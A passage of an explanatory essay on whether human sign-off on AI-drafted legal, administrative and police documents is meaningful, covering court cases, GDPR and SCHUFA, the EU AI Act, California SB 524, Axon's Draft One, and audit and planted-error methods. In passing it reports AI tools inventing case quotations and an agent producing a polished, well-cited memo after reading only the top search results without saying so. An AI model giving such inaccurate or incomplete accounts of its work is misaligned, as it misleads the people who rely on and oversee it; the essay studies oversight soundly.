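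On appeal, two federal agencies supported Bock. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015) quotes their argument that four seconds was too short to "form a professional judgment about the appropriate action to take." The appeals court never ruled on that argument. In July 2016 it sent the case back because the Supreme Court had just clarified what injury a person must suffer before suing in federal court, according to Burr & Forman's *Third Circuit Remands Meaningful Attorney Review FDCPA Decision* (2016). Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Court Finds Lack of Attorney Meaningful Involvement Sufficient for Article III Standing* (2017) reports that the trial court decided the lack of review had injured Bock concretely and ruled for him again.

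Bock could prove his case because the firm's software had recorded the time and the lawyer had to testify about it. Many AI drafts would have the same kind of log. But review time mainly exposes extreme cases. The Los Angeles court staff who review debt cases have about 60 times as long per case as Pressler's lawyer took, and they still missed serious defects. A lawyer could also leave a file open without reading it. And four seconds might be enough for a signer who already knew the case well, although someone approving 672 lawsuits in a day can't know them all that well.

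### Control over the drafting

The US National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids engineers to sign plans in subjects where they lack competence, or plans "not prepared under their direction and control." The second requirement applies while the plans are being prepared, before there is anything to review. An engineer who seals finished plans received from a stranger breaks it even if the design is sound. State licensing laws contain similar rules.

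The rule addresses omissions. Someone who directed the work knows which loads the team considered and which soil tests it skipped, while someone who sees only the finished drawing has to guess. The judge in *Anderson* had some control over the drafting because he decided the main findings before the lawyer began, but the judge in *Clifford* had much less.

It's harder to say when an AI system works under an engineer's direction and control. An engineer who sets the design limits, chooses the method and tests intermediate results seems to satisfy the rule. One who types a single request and receives a complete plan has given an instruction, but may not know how the system chose the beam sizes. Checking the plan afterwards would be sensible, but it's not clear that this would count as directing the work. A strict reading of the rule could also forbid useful work, since an experienced engineer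 may be able to verify a design thoroughly without having supervised it.

### European and British rules on automated decisions

European data protection law comes closest to a test of how much the signed result depends on the machine. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having a person approve each result.

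In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that the banks that bought its scores made the decisions. The referring German court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the law would have a gap, because the agency would claim not to decide and the bank would be unable to explain the score.

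The bank had formal authority to grant or refuse any loan, but the Court judged real authority by what usually happened. Applied to drafting, the same reasoning would be awkward for an agency whose officials nearly always sign what an AI system recommends. But the case concerned a score about a person, and the Court didn't decide whether the same reasoning covers a drafted letter or judgment.

Agreement rates are also ambiguous evidence of review. Suppose an AI system recommends refusing 300 benefit claims and an official refuses 297 of them. The official may have checked every claim and found three mistakes, or may have signed 297 without reading them and stopped only at three that looked odd. The high rate of agreement between Supreme Court clerks and justices was hard to interpret for the same reason.

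Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so the phrase could become more precise.

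In Britain, a finding that human involvement was meaningless doesn't automatically cancel a decision. The Act loosened the old restrictions, so organisations may now make many significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them object, contest the result and obtain human intervention. For an applicant, that could be better than nominal sign-off by an official, because the organisation must at least offer a way to reach a person. The tightest limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

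Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. High-risk uses include helping judges research facts and law and apply the law to a case, but not purely administrative tasks. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses like these.

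Article 14 is sensible, since a signer who can't reject a draft can't review it meaningfully, but a supplier could meet its design requirements with a system whose users seldom reject a wrong draft. The trained doctors in the Pakistani trial were free to ignore the AI, and its faulty recommendations still lowered their scores.

### Rules for AI drafts in American courts

American courts have mostly responded to AI drafting by repeating that the signer is responsible. After two New York lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief in 2023 citing nonexistent cases from ChatGPT, judges began issuing orders about AI. The first, from Judge Brantley Starr in Dallas, required anyone filing a document to certify either that AI had drafted none of it or that a person had checked the AI's language for accuracy, using printed reports or a traditional legal database (Browning 2025, *The Dawn of the "AI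 Judge"?*). More than sixty judges followed with rules ranging from disclosure requirements to bans.

The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that later took the Mississippi case away from Judge Wingate, proposed a similar certificate for lawyers appearing before it, but dropped the idea after receiving 13 public comments. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) explains that many of the comments called the rule unnecessary because lawyers already had a duty to file accurate documents. Elrod agreed that the existing rules were enough.

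In *Fletcher* the court applied them to a lawyer's reply brief in which it found 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. Asked how she had verified the brief, the lawyer first said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and didn't mention AI. When the court asked directly, she admitted using AI, but said she had used it only to organise and tidy her arguments. The judges searched the free databases she named and couldn't find the quotations. She never described any steps to check her factual assertions, so they concluded that she had taken none. They fined her $2,500 and said a franker answer would probably have earned a lighter penalty.

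Lawyers have to answer such questions, unlike the Secretary of Agriculture after 1941, and a court can hold their silence against them. This makes nominal sign-off far easier to prove against lawyers than against judges. Judge Wingate's explanation came out only because a senator wrote to him.

The appeal in *Fletcher* succeeded. It challenged penalties against another lawyer at the same firm for failing to investigate a client's claims before suing, and the court had cancelled those penalties six weeks earlier. The false quotations may not have affected the result, but that didn't excuse the lawyer, who was responsible for her brief whatever the outcome.

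In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the Sixth Circuit held that a court-appointed defence lawyer should have supervised an AI tool's work himself or had another lawyer do it, rather than leaving it to "staff". His staff had drafted two briefs with CoCounsel, a tool from the company behind Westlaw. State Bar of Michigan's *United States v. Farris* (2026) reports that the cases cited were real but that three citations were faulty, with quotations that didn't appear in the cases and, in two instances, a misstated ruling. Although the lawyer had a clean record and candidly admitted the problem, the court removed him, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

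That is more demanding than Starr's certificate, which let any human being do the checking, and more demanding than what judges require of themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) quotes the federal judiciary's summary of its interim guidance. The guidance cautions judges and staff against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, including deciding cases, and recommends extreme caution on novel legal questions. It also recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces, and includes a reminder that they are accountable for it.

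Independently verifying findings about witnesses would use up much of the time the AI draft saved. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, predicts that some judges who delegate heavily to clerks won't do these checks. The judiciary's administrative office told the Senate that it doesn't systematically track incidents involving AI, so it would have trouble finding out whether judges skip them.

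More formal rules don't seem close. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the federal judiciary's attempt to write AI rules has stalled over the burden on lawyers, the speed of the technology and how to define AI. Officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. AI is hard to define, since judges in Jaitley and colleagues' survey couldn't agree on what counted as AI even when describing their own habits.

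Holding signers responsible after the fact works only if it changes what they do before signing. Suppose checking a brief properly takes five hours of a lawyer's time, worth $1,500, and one unchecked brief in four leads to a $2,500 fine. The expected fine for skipping the check is $625, so a lawyer who weighed only the fine against the time would skip it. The risk of embarrassment, discipline and lost fees gives the lawyer considerably more reason to check. Still, Elrod cites a count of 239 American cases involving lawyers' AI hallucinations and says the problem is getting worse. The count would rise with AI use even if lawyers were becoming more careful, so it doesn't prove that penalties have failed.

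### What each rule examines

The rules differ in what a court or regulator looks at, and so in which wrong drafts can get past them.

| Rule | What matters | How a wrong draft could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| *Morgan* (1936) | Knowledge: the signer considered the evidence | The signer considered it and missed the error, or never looked and nobody can ask |
| *Anderson* | Result: no clear error in the findings | The draft chose the worse of two plausible readings |
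| *Cojocaru* | Independence: the judge thought about the issues | The judge thought about them and copied a mistake |
| *Bock* | Time and professional judgment | The signer spent longer but checked badly |
| Engineers' code | Control over how the work was done | The engineer directed the work badly |
| SCHUFA ruling | Power: how far the decision depends on the machine | The decider often overrules the machine, but in the wrong cases |
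| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Power: the overseer is able to reject the output | The overseer could reject it but doesn't |
| *Fletcher* and *Farris* | Responsibility for the finished document | Nobody notices the error |

Suppose an AI system drafts a decision denying unemployment benefits because a worker resigned. The worker testified that her manager had told her to leave, which would entitle her to benefits, but the draft omits this. The referee held the hearing a month ago and has forgotten the testimony. The referee reads the draft for 15 minutes, confirms that every case it cites is real, and signs.

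She would satisfy most of these rules. She heard the evidence, as *Morgan* requires, and spent 225 times as long as Pressler's lawyer did. Her citations are accurate, and she was free to reject the draft, though she didn't control how the AI system selected the facts. A court following the reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling might look at how often she departs from the system's recommendations, which can't be determined from a single decision.

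The worker's best chance is an appeal in which someone checks the transcript. If she has a lawyer, the lawyer will probably find the missing testimony. Even then, the court may ask only whether the evidence could support the referee's finding, and the manager's testimony that the worker resigned might be enough. The court will defer to the referee for the reason Hughes gave in 1936, assuming that she weighed both accounts, although she saw only one in the draft.

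## What would make approval of an AI draft meaningful?

The referee in the unemployment case satisfied most of the legal tests and still signed a wrong decision. To catch the missing testimony, she needed the hearing transcript, enough knowledge of unemployment law to see why the manager's words mattered, and time to read. She also needed to be free to reject the draft without suffering for it, and to have a view of the case that didn't come from the draft. If even one of these had been missing, she would probably have signed anyway.

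Meaningful approval therefore requires source material, competence, time, the power to refuse, and an independent view. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a similar list for people who oversee AI systems in general: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and "fitting intentions", which roughly means wanting to do the job properly. A signer could have all the documents and enough time and still not care. An employer can't do much about that directly, but it can at least avoid punishing people who reject drafts.

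All five conditions have to hold for the same file. If each holds in 80 percent of files, independently of the others, all five hold in only about 33 percent.

| Condition | A sign that it holds | How the sign can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | A log shows that the signer opened the record as well as the draft | The signer may have opened it without reading it |
| Competence | The signer decides test files correctly without a draft | Test files may be easier than real ones |
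| Time | The workload leaves as long per file as a careful review takes | The signer may spend the time on something else |
| Power to refuse | Signers get extra time after rejecting a draft, and those who reject many get normal ratings | Colleagues may still resent the delay |
| Independent view | The signer wrote a dated note of a provisional decision before opening the draft | The note may be a guess |

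Signers may lose competence if they only review drafts. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) asks when a lawyer who has spent two years checking AI-drafted contracts without writing any would stop noticing a strategic omission. It offers an argument rather than data, but the worry is reasonable. Having signers write one document in ten from scratch would keep them in practice and show how well they draft without AI, though it would use up about a tenth of the time that AI saves.

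Rejecting a draft can carry a penalty that nobody intended. If a Nevada referee who rejects a draft has to start again, one rejection takes as long as 6 to 18 approvals. A referee with a daily target would notice the difference even if no manager complained.

### Deciding before reading the draft

The most direct way to get an independent view is to make signers record a decision before they can open the draft, which researchers call *cognitive forcing*. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that reviews the research, reports that cognitive forcing reduces automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations of the AI's advice do. But in a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, three versions of it failed, particularly among participants who were less inclined to think hard. Writing down an answer first also didn't reliably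 protect the dermatology doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study.

The note is useful even if it doesn't protect the signer, because it shows where the draft may have changed the result. If a judge's notes differ from the signed orders in 12 files out of 100, a colleague can reread those 12. The draft may have led the judge to a better decision in most of them, but nobody could have found them without the notes.

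A signer who decides first still has to read the file. If a file takes an hour to read and two hours to write up, delegating the draft saves most of the two hours of writing but none of the reading. It saves much less when reading is most of the work, as in reviewing a long trial record.

### A draft for each side

A signer could instead receive two drafts, one for each outcome. The computer scientist Tim Miller made a related proposal, called Evaluative AI, in 2023. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes it, a system should give the evidence for and against each possible answer instead of recommending one.

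In the unemployment case, a draft in the worker's favour would have had to explain why she was entitled to benefits, and her testimony about the manager was the obvious reason. The referee would then have seen that testimony without opening the transcript. With two drafts, the referee also has to choose between them instead of signing whatever arrives.

Reviewing two drafts instead of one is promising in theory, but there is little evidence yet from people who sign documents. It takes longer, and an AI system can write a polished argument for a hopeless case, which may make an easy decision look close. If the same system searched the record once for both drafts, both may leave out the same document. The approach suits a ruling with two possible results much better than a reply to a patient, which could take many forms.

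### Making claims easy to check

Linking each claim to the exact line of the record makes checking faster. In Lijo's model of checking as a search, faster checking improves quality more than better drafts do. If links halved the average time it takes to find an error in his example, the share of drafts signed with an error still in them would also halve, from 0.85 percent to about 0.42 percent.

The experiments partly support this. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources. But CORA's citations seemed to make doctors more willing to accept its mistakes. Listed sources may reassure people who don't open them, so a link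 to the relevant sentence is probably safer than a reference to a forty-page guideline.

Links to sources can't show a reader what a draft leaves out. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) asked an AI agent whether the government had answered the main objections to a federal rule that had drawn 88,800 public comments. The agent produced a well-organised memo with precise citations in 18 minutes. When they inspected its steps, they found that it had retrieved only the top ten results of each search. A judge who checked every citation in the memo would have found nothing wrong and might still have missed an objection that only one group had raised.

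A draft should come with a list of the searches the system ran and the documents it didn't open. Ho and Martin's hypothetical judge could have used that list to see where to look, though someone would still have to read it.

### Keeping signers alert

Better drafts create another problem, because their errors are rarer and people are bad at finding rare things. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises experiments in which people missed a larger share of targets when targets appeared 2 percent of the time than when they appeared half the time. People also looked at fewer objects and answered "nothing there" faster when targets were rare.

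Many airports deal with this by using software that adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then immediately tells the screener that the threat was fictitious. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that planted targets helped people find real ones, and tests whether this still works when the planted and real targets look different. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes doing the same with AI assistance, where an organisation quietly puts mistakes into the AI's output and sees whether users reject them.

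Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts contain a real error and an agency plants errors in another 30. If a signer catches 18 of the 30 planted errors, or 60 percent, that suggests about 8 of the real errors got through. Planting errors is one of the few ways to estimate how many errors nobody noticed. But it works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. It also raises the share of faulty drafts from 2 to 5 percent, which may make signers more careful than usual.

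Planting errors in drafts has other drawbacks. The software must remove the planted error before the document goes out, since a fictitious drug dose in a real letter would be dangerous. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) warn in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that unrealistic images could make the airport method less effective. Similarly, planting invented case citations would teach judges to look for invented citations rather than other errors. Planted omissions would be better practice, but they are harder to make.

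Agencies could also limit how many files a person may sign. If careful review takes 40 minutes and a signer has six hours a day for it, the limit is nine files a day. The support for this is mostly indirect. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts less checking per file as files multiply, and the law students who did well on debt cases had more than twice as long as the court's own staff. A limit would give signers enough time to review each file but wouldn't guarantee that they used it. It would also make people wait longer for decisions.

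### Police reports and Draft One

Police reports are a good test of these ideas because officers already sign AI drafts in large numbers. The best-known product is Draft One, from Axon, which also dominates the market for police body cameras. According to the ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group, an officer selects a recording, the software transcribes the sound, and OpenAI's GPT-4 turns the transcript into a first-person narrative in the usual police report format.

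The officer is in some ways an ideal signer, because the officer was at the scene and has the video. But the draft, written in the officer's own voice, arrives before the officer has written anything and may affect what the officer remembers. EFF, a digital rights group that investigated Draft One in 2025, points out that the software works only from speech, not the picture. EFF raises the case of a suspect who says "yeah" throughout a conversation only to show that he is listening, which an AI system might write up as agreement or even a confession.

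Draft One has some safeguards. It leaves gaps in brackets where officers should add what they saw, although officers can delete the brackets without adding anything. Before copying the text into a report, the officer signs a statement that they have reviewed it and made the necessary edits. Axon told one Colorado department about a bug that had at least three times let officers get around the checks meant to stop them submitting unread reports. Departments can also have each report state that Draft One helped write it, but not all do.

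That choice determines whether anyone can study the reports later. Palm Beach County's sheriff's office, which required the statement, found more than 3,000 reports from about four months by searching for the product's name. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they couldn't produce a list. Axon's logs show that an officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer changed.

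Nobody can tell afterwards what the officer changed either, because Draft One deletes the draft when the officer closes the window. An Axon product manager said "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Axon replied in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* that a human officer must edit, review and approve every report, and that police have long saved only the final version.

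The comparison with older practice isn't convincing, because an officer who writes alone discards only their own work. Draft One's first version shows what the software contributed, and comparing it with the final report is the simplest way to find out whether the officer corrected anything. If a report falsely describes a threatening gesture, only the missing draft could show whether that detail came from the officer or the software.

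An editor did this kind of tracing in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), asking journalists who had made short news videos with an AI tool where each mistake had come from. The tool had introduced 11 of the 15 major errors, and the journalists had accepted and filmed them. But the editor had to rely on what the journalists remembered, which is a poor method when an officer could be disciplined based on the answer.

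Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused all police narratives written with AI help. California instead regulated them through SB 524, which it adopted in October 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly had warned that officers might trust the software too much and review its output less.

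*California SB 524* (full text in AGORA) requires any report that AI wrote "either fully or in part" to disclose this and name each program. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage was used to generate the draft. The draft doesn't count as the officer's own statement, so a defence lawyer can't present the software's mistake as something the officer said, which partly answers Axon's worry.

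The most valuable part of the law is the requirement to keep the draft. The signature adds little, because Draft One already prompted officers to sign. Disclosure helps defence lawyers see which reports deserve a closer look, but the required sentence is the same whether AI wrote the whole report or one paragraph. The law also only requires agencies to keep the first draft. An officer who dislikes it could generate another, which the law does not clearly require the agency to keep. The law also does not require anyone to compare the drafts with the reports.

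Courts have been slower to disclose their own AI use. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that people won't know the tool is being used in their cases.

### Judge Rodriguez's experiment

In *Judging AI*, Xavier Rodriguez (2025) describes testing AI drafting on the record of a trial about a Texas election law. The trial had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. Rodriguez loaded this material into Merlin, a document-search product, and asked it to draft findings on one part of the case, the plaintiffs' claim that a ban on paid canvassing in the presence of mail-in ballots violated their right to free speech.

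He had already published his own findings, so the AI draft couldn't anchor his decision, and he could judge it against a record he knew thoroughly. He kept those findings out of the system so that it couldn't copy them.

The first draft was poor. Only two or three of its twelve pages were relevant, and it discussed people who were no longer in the case. It applied the same legal standard Rodriguez had already chosen, but he suspected that the draft used the plaintiffs' proposal only because they had filed more briefs. A judge who hadn't already settled the standard might have mistaken the draft for independent support for that proposal.

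Rodriguez then asked for facts only, with detailed instructions, and found the ten-page result impressive. It gave specific, accurate examples of groups that had cancelled events or stopped helping voters. But his instructions had asked for findings "showing how" the law limited the plaintiffs' speech, and for examples of witnesses' confusion about it. He had already ruled for the plaintiffs, so this was a fair test of whether AI can write up a judge's conclusion, but not of whether it would reach that conclusion itself. A judge who used the same instructions before deciding would have received a draft made one-sided by the judge's own wording. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better on the first request.

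In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit reversed Rodriguez's ruling in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*. Jones (2026) held that he had relied on hypothetical examples and misapplied the law. In a footnote, she mentioned a newspaper interview in which he described using AI as an "adjunct" to his work on a Texas election case. She wrote, "Whether it was this case is uncertain," and warned that the public must not think judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools."

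It was this case, but the footnote left out the timing. JetStream points out that the interview made clear he tried the AI draft after finishing his opinion. He had also written this in his 2025 article. "Adjunct" isn't entirely wrong, because the article also describes his chambers using Merlin to find exhibits and testimony while working on the findings. But finding an exhibit is very different from outsourcing a judgment, and the reversal doesn't depend on AI.

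A dated log of the requests and drafts would have settled the matter in minutes. Such records can show that a signer reviewed the work carefully, as well as reveal when someone didn't.

### A place for courts to test AI

Rodriguez had to arrange his own experiment with a vendor. Ho and Martin want the judiciary to run a secure system in which judges can give the same task to several leading models, inspect each model's steps, and compare the answers with known outcomes. The system would start with public records. Contracts would bar suppliers from keeping the data or training on it, and require them to announce important changes to a model. The system would also record which version produced each answer, since a result might not recur after an update.

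Ho and Martin want a private AI platform that the judiciary controls and that favours no supplier, partly because AI companies appear in court themselves and shouldn't learn what a judge has been asking. *AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff* (2025) announced a smaller version, which the National Center for State Courts runs with the Thomson Reuters Institute. Stanford's equivalent needs one or two full-time engineers and some part-time help, and its models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month for nearly 40,000 people.

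Testing the drafter on old files would help signers mainly by giving them a realistic idea of how often it is wrong. In Lijo's model, if drafts are wrong more than about 8.5 percent of the time, a signer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of ten loses 33.5 minutes per file, counting later damage, while one who overestimates it by the same factor loses about 7 minutes. A signer who has to guess should therefore guess high. But testing can't show whether anyone checks the drafts in real cases, and a judge who sees a model do well on a hundred old files may become too relaxed about the next one.

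### Measuring the drafter's influence

An agency that keeps its AI drafts can compare them with what people signed. One measure is *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) explores similar measures of AI's influence on writing. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people looked for problems in AI systems and could have another AI write their reports. They submitted 150 of 160 AI-written reports without edits. One participant admitted that with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it."

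That remark suggests that an unedited report can mean an unexamined one, but edit distance alone doesn't show whether the signer examined the draft. A one-word change can matter more than a hundred others, and some of the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study edited faulty replies but left the errors in. Signers who know that someone is counting their edits can also make a few pointless changes.

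Review time is mainly useful for catching extreme cases, such as the four-second look at Bock's lawsuit, because a signer can leave a file open without reading it.

A signer's rejection rate depends on the drafts as much as on the signer. Suppose two officials each receive 1,000 drafts and reject 20. The first received 20 bad drafts and caught them all. The second received 200, caught 20 and signed the other 180. A low rate may mean that the drafts were good, and a high rate may mean that the signer is rejecting good drafts. Planting errors in the drafts would distinguish the two officials, because we would know how many planted errors each had to catch.

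Random assignment is the most direct way to answer the replacement question. Suppose an agency has two AI systems it considers equally good and tosses a coin to decide which one drafts each decision. If workers win 62 percent of the files one system drafts and 50 percent of the other's, the choice of drafter changes the result, on balance, in about 12 percent of files. The margin of error is roughly 10 points either way with 200 files per system, and about 3 with 2,000.

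This test can fail badly if both systems omit the same kind of testimony. Workers will then win equally often with either, and the drafters will appear to have no influence even if the referees sign everything. Giving some referees deliberately slanted drafts would reveal more, but no agency should do that to people with live claims. An agency could instead use closed cases with referees who have never seen them, though the referees may read more carefully when they know it's an exercise.

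### Auditing signed files

A random audit checks for wrong decisions, whatever their cause. The agency picks signed files at random, and a second person decides each one from the record without seeing the draft or the signed decision. Seeing the signed decision would anchor that person as the draft anchored the signer.

Suppose 2 percent of signed files contain an error that changed the outcome. The chance that a random file has no such error is 0.98, so the chance that n files include at least one is:

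1 − 0.98ⁿ

If 2 percent of files contain errors, an audit of 150 randomly chosen files has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. As a rule of thumb, the number of files needed for that chance is 3 divided by the error rate, so an agency worried about errors in 1 percent of files needs to audit about 300. If an audit of 150 files finds no errors, the agency can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 2 percent.

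The second person may miss errors in the files they check. If they notice only 60 percent of them, the agency needs about 250 files for a 95 percent chance of finding one. Even then, the agency would know little about how common errors are. An audit of 150 files that finds 3 errors is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 6 percent. The agency would need more than 1,100 files from each year to tell reliably whether the rate had doubled from 2 to 4 percent.

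Careful people disagree about close cases even when no AI is involved. If two referees working without drafts reach different results in 8 percent of files, and the audit disagrees with 10 percent of the AI-assisted decisions, the drafts may account for only the extra 2 points. For this reason, Lijo recommends auditing both AI-assisted and unassisted decisions, with auditors who don't know which is which.

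The audit would take little time compared with what AI drafting saves. If deciding a Nevada appeal afresh takes three hours, 150 audits take 450 hours. An agency that saved two and a half hours on each of 10,000 appeals would save 25,000 hours, so the audit would use less than 2 percent of the savings. Because it examines only 1.5 percent of the files, it would do little for most people who received wrong decisions, but it would show the agency whether its review works.

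### Ben Green's objection

All these measures make sense only if human approval is worth improving. In 2022 the technology policy scholar Ben Green questioned whether it is, after surveying 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. In his view, the policies then make matters worse, because a human signature makes a flawed system look safe and lets agencies and suppliers avoid blame when it fails.

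Some evidence supports the second part. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was involved. The safeguard has also become more popular since Green wrote. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as quickly becoming the default answer in US policy on government AI. The EU's data protection supervisor agrees with much of the criticism, warning that adding a human doesn't in itself produce better outcomes and shouldn't excuse anyone from responsibility for the system (EDPS, 2025).

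One reply is that Green's first claim is too broad. The law students checking debt cases caught most of the AI's errors with links and a checklist, so people can do this work under some conditions. But that doesn't help Green's opponents much unless agencies provide those conditions, and a law that requires only a signature gives them little reason to.

Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable and wants institutions to plan for it, as democracies do with politicians. He distinguishes people who can change a decision while it is being made from those who check and correct it afterwards. His remedies include making overseers give reasons, limiting their terms, having groups decide, and letting affected people challenge the result. A random audit fits this approach well because it doesn't depend on the signer's diligence. But auditors can get careless too, and an agency that appoints its own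 auditors may not want to hear about problems.

A more radical option is to drop the signature where it adds nothing. Laux notes that some aircraft makers let automated systems overrule pilots for safety reasons. If an AI system decides a simple type of claim more accurately than officials do, an agency could openly let it decide, audit the results, and give everyone a quick appeal to a person with time to listen. This would be more honest than having an official approve hundreds of decisions a day. It would be a poor choice for a death-penalty case, where people reasonably want a judge to take responsibility, or for a police report, which is worthless as testimony unless a witness vouches for it.

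Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit both for public approval. This seems right, and planted errors and random audits could supply the evidence. A police department that can't list which of its reports began as AI drafts couldn't begin to gather it.
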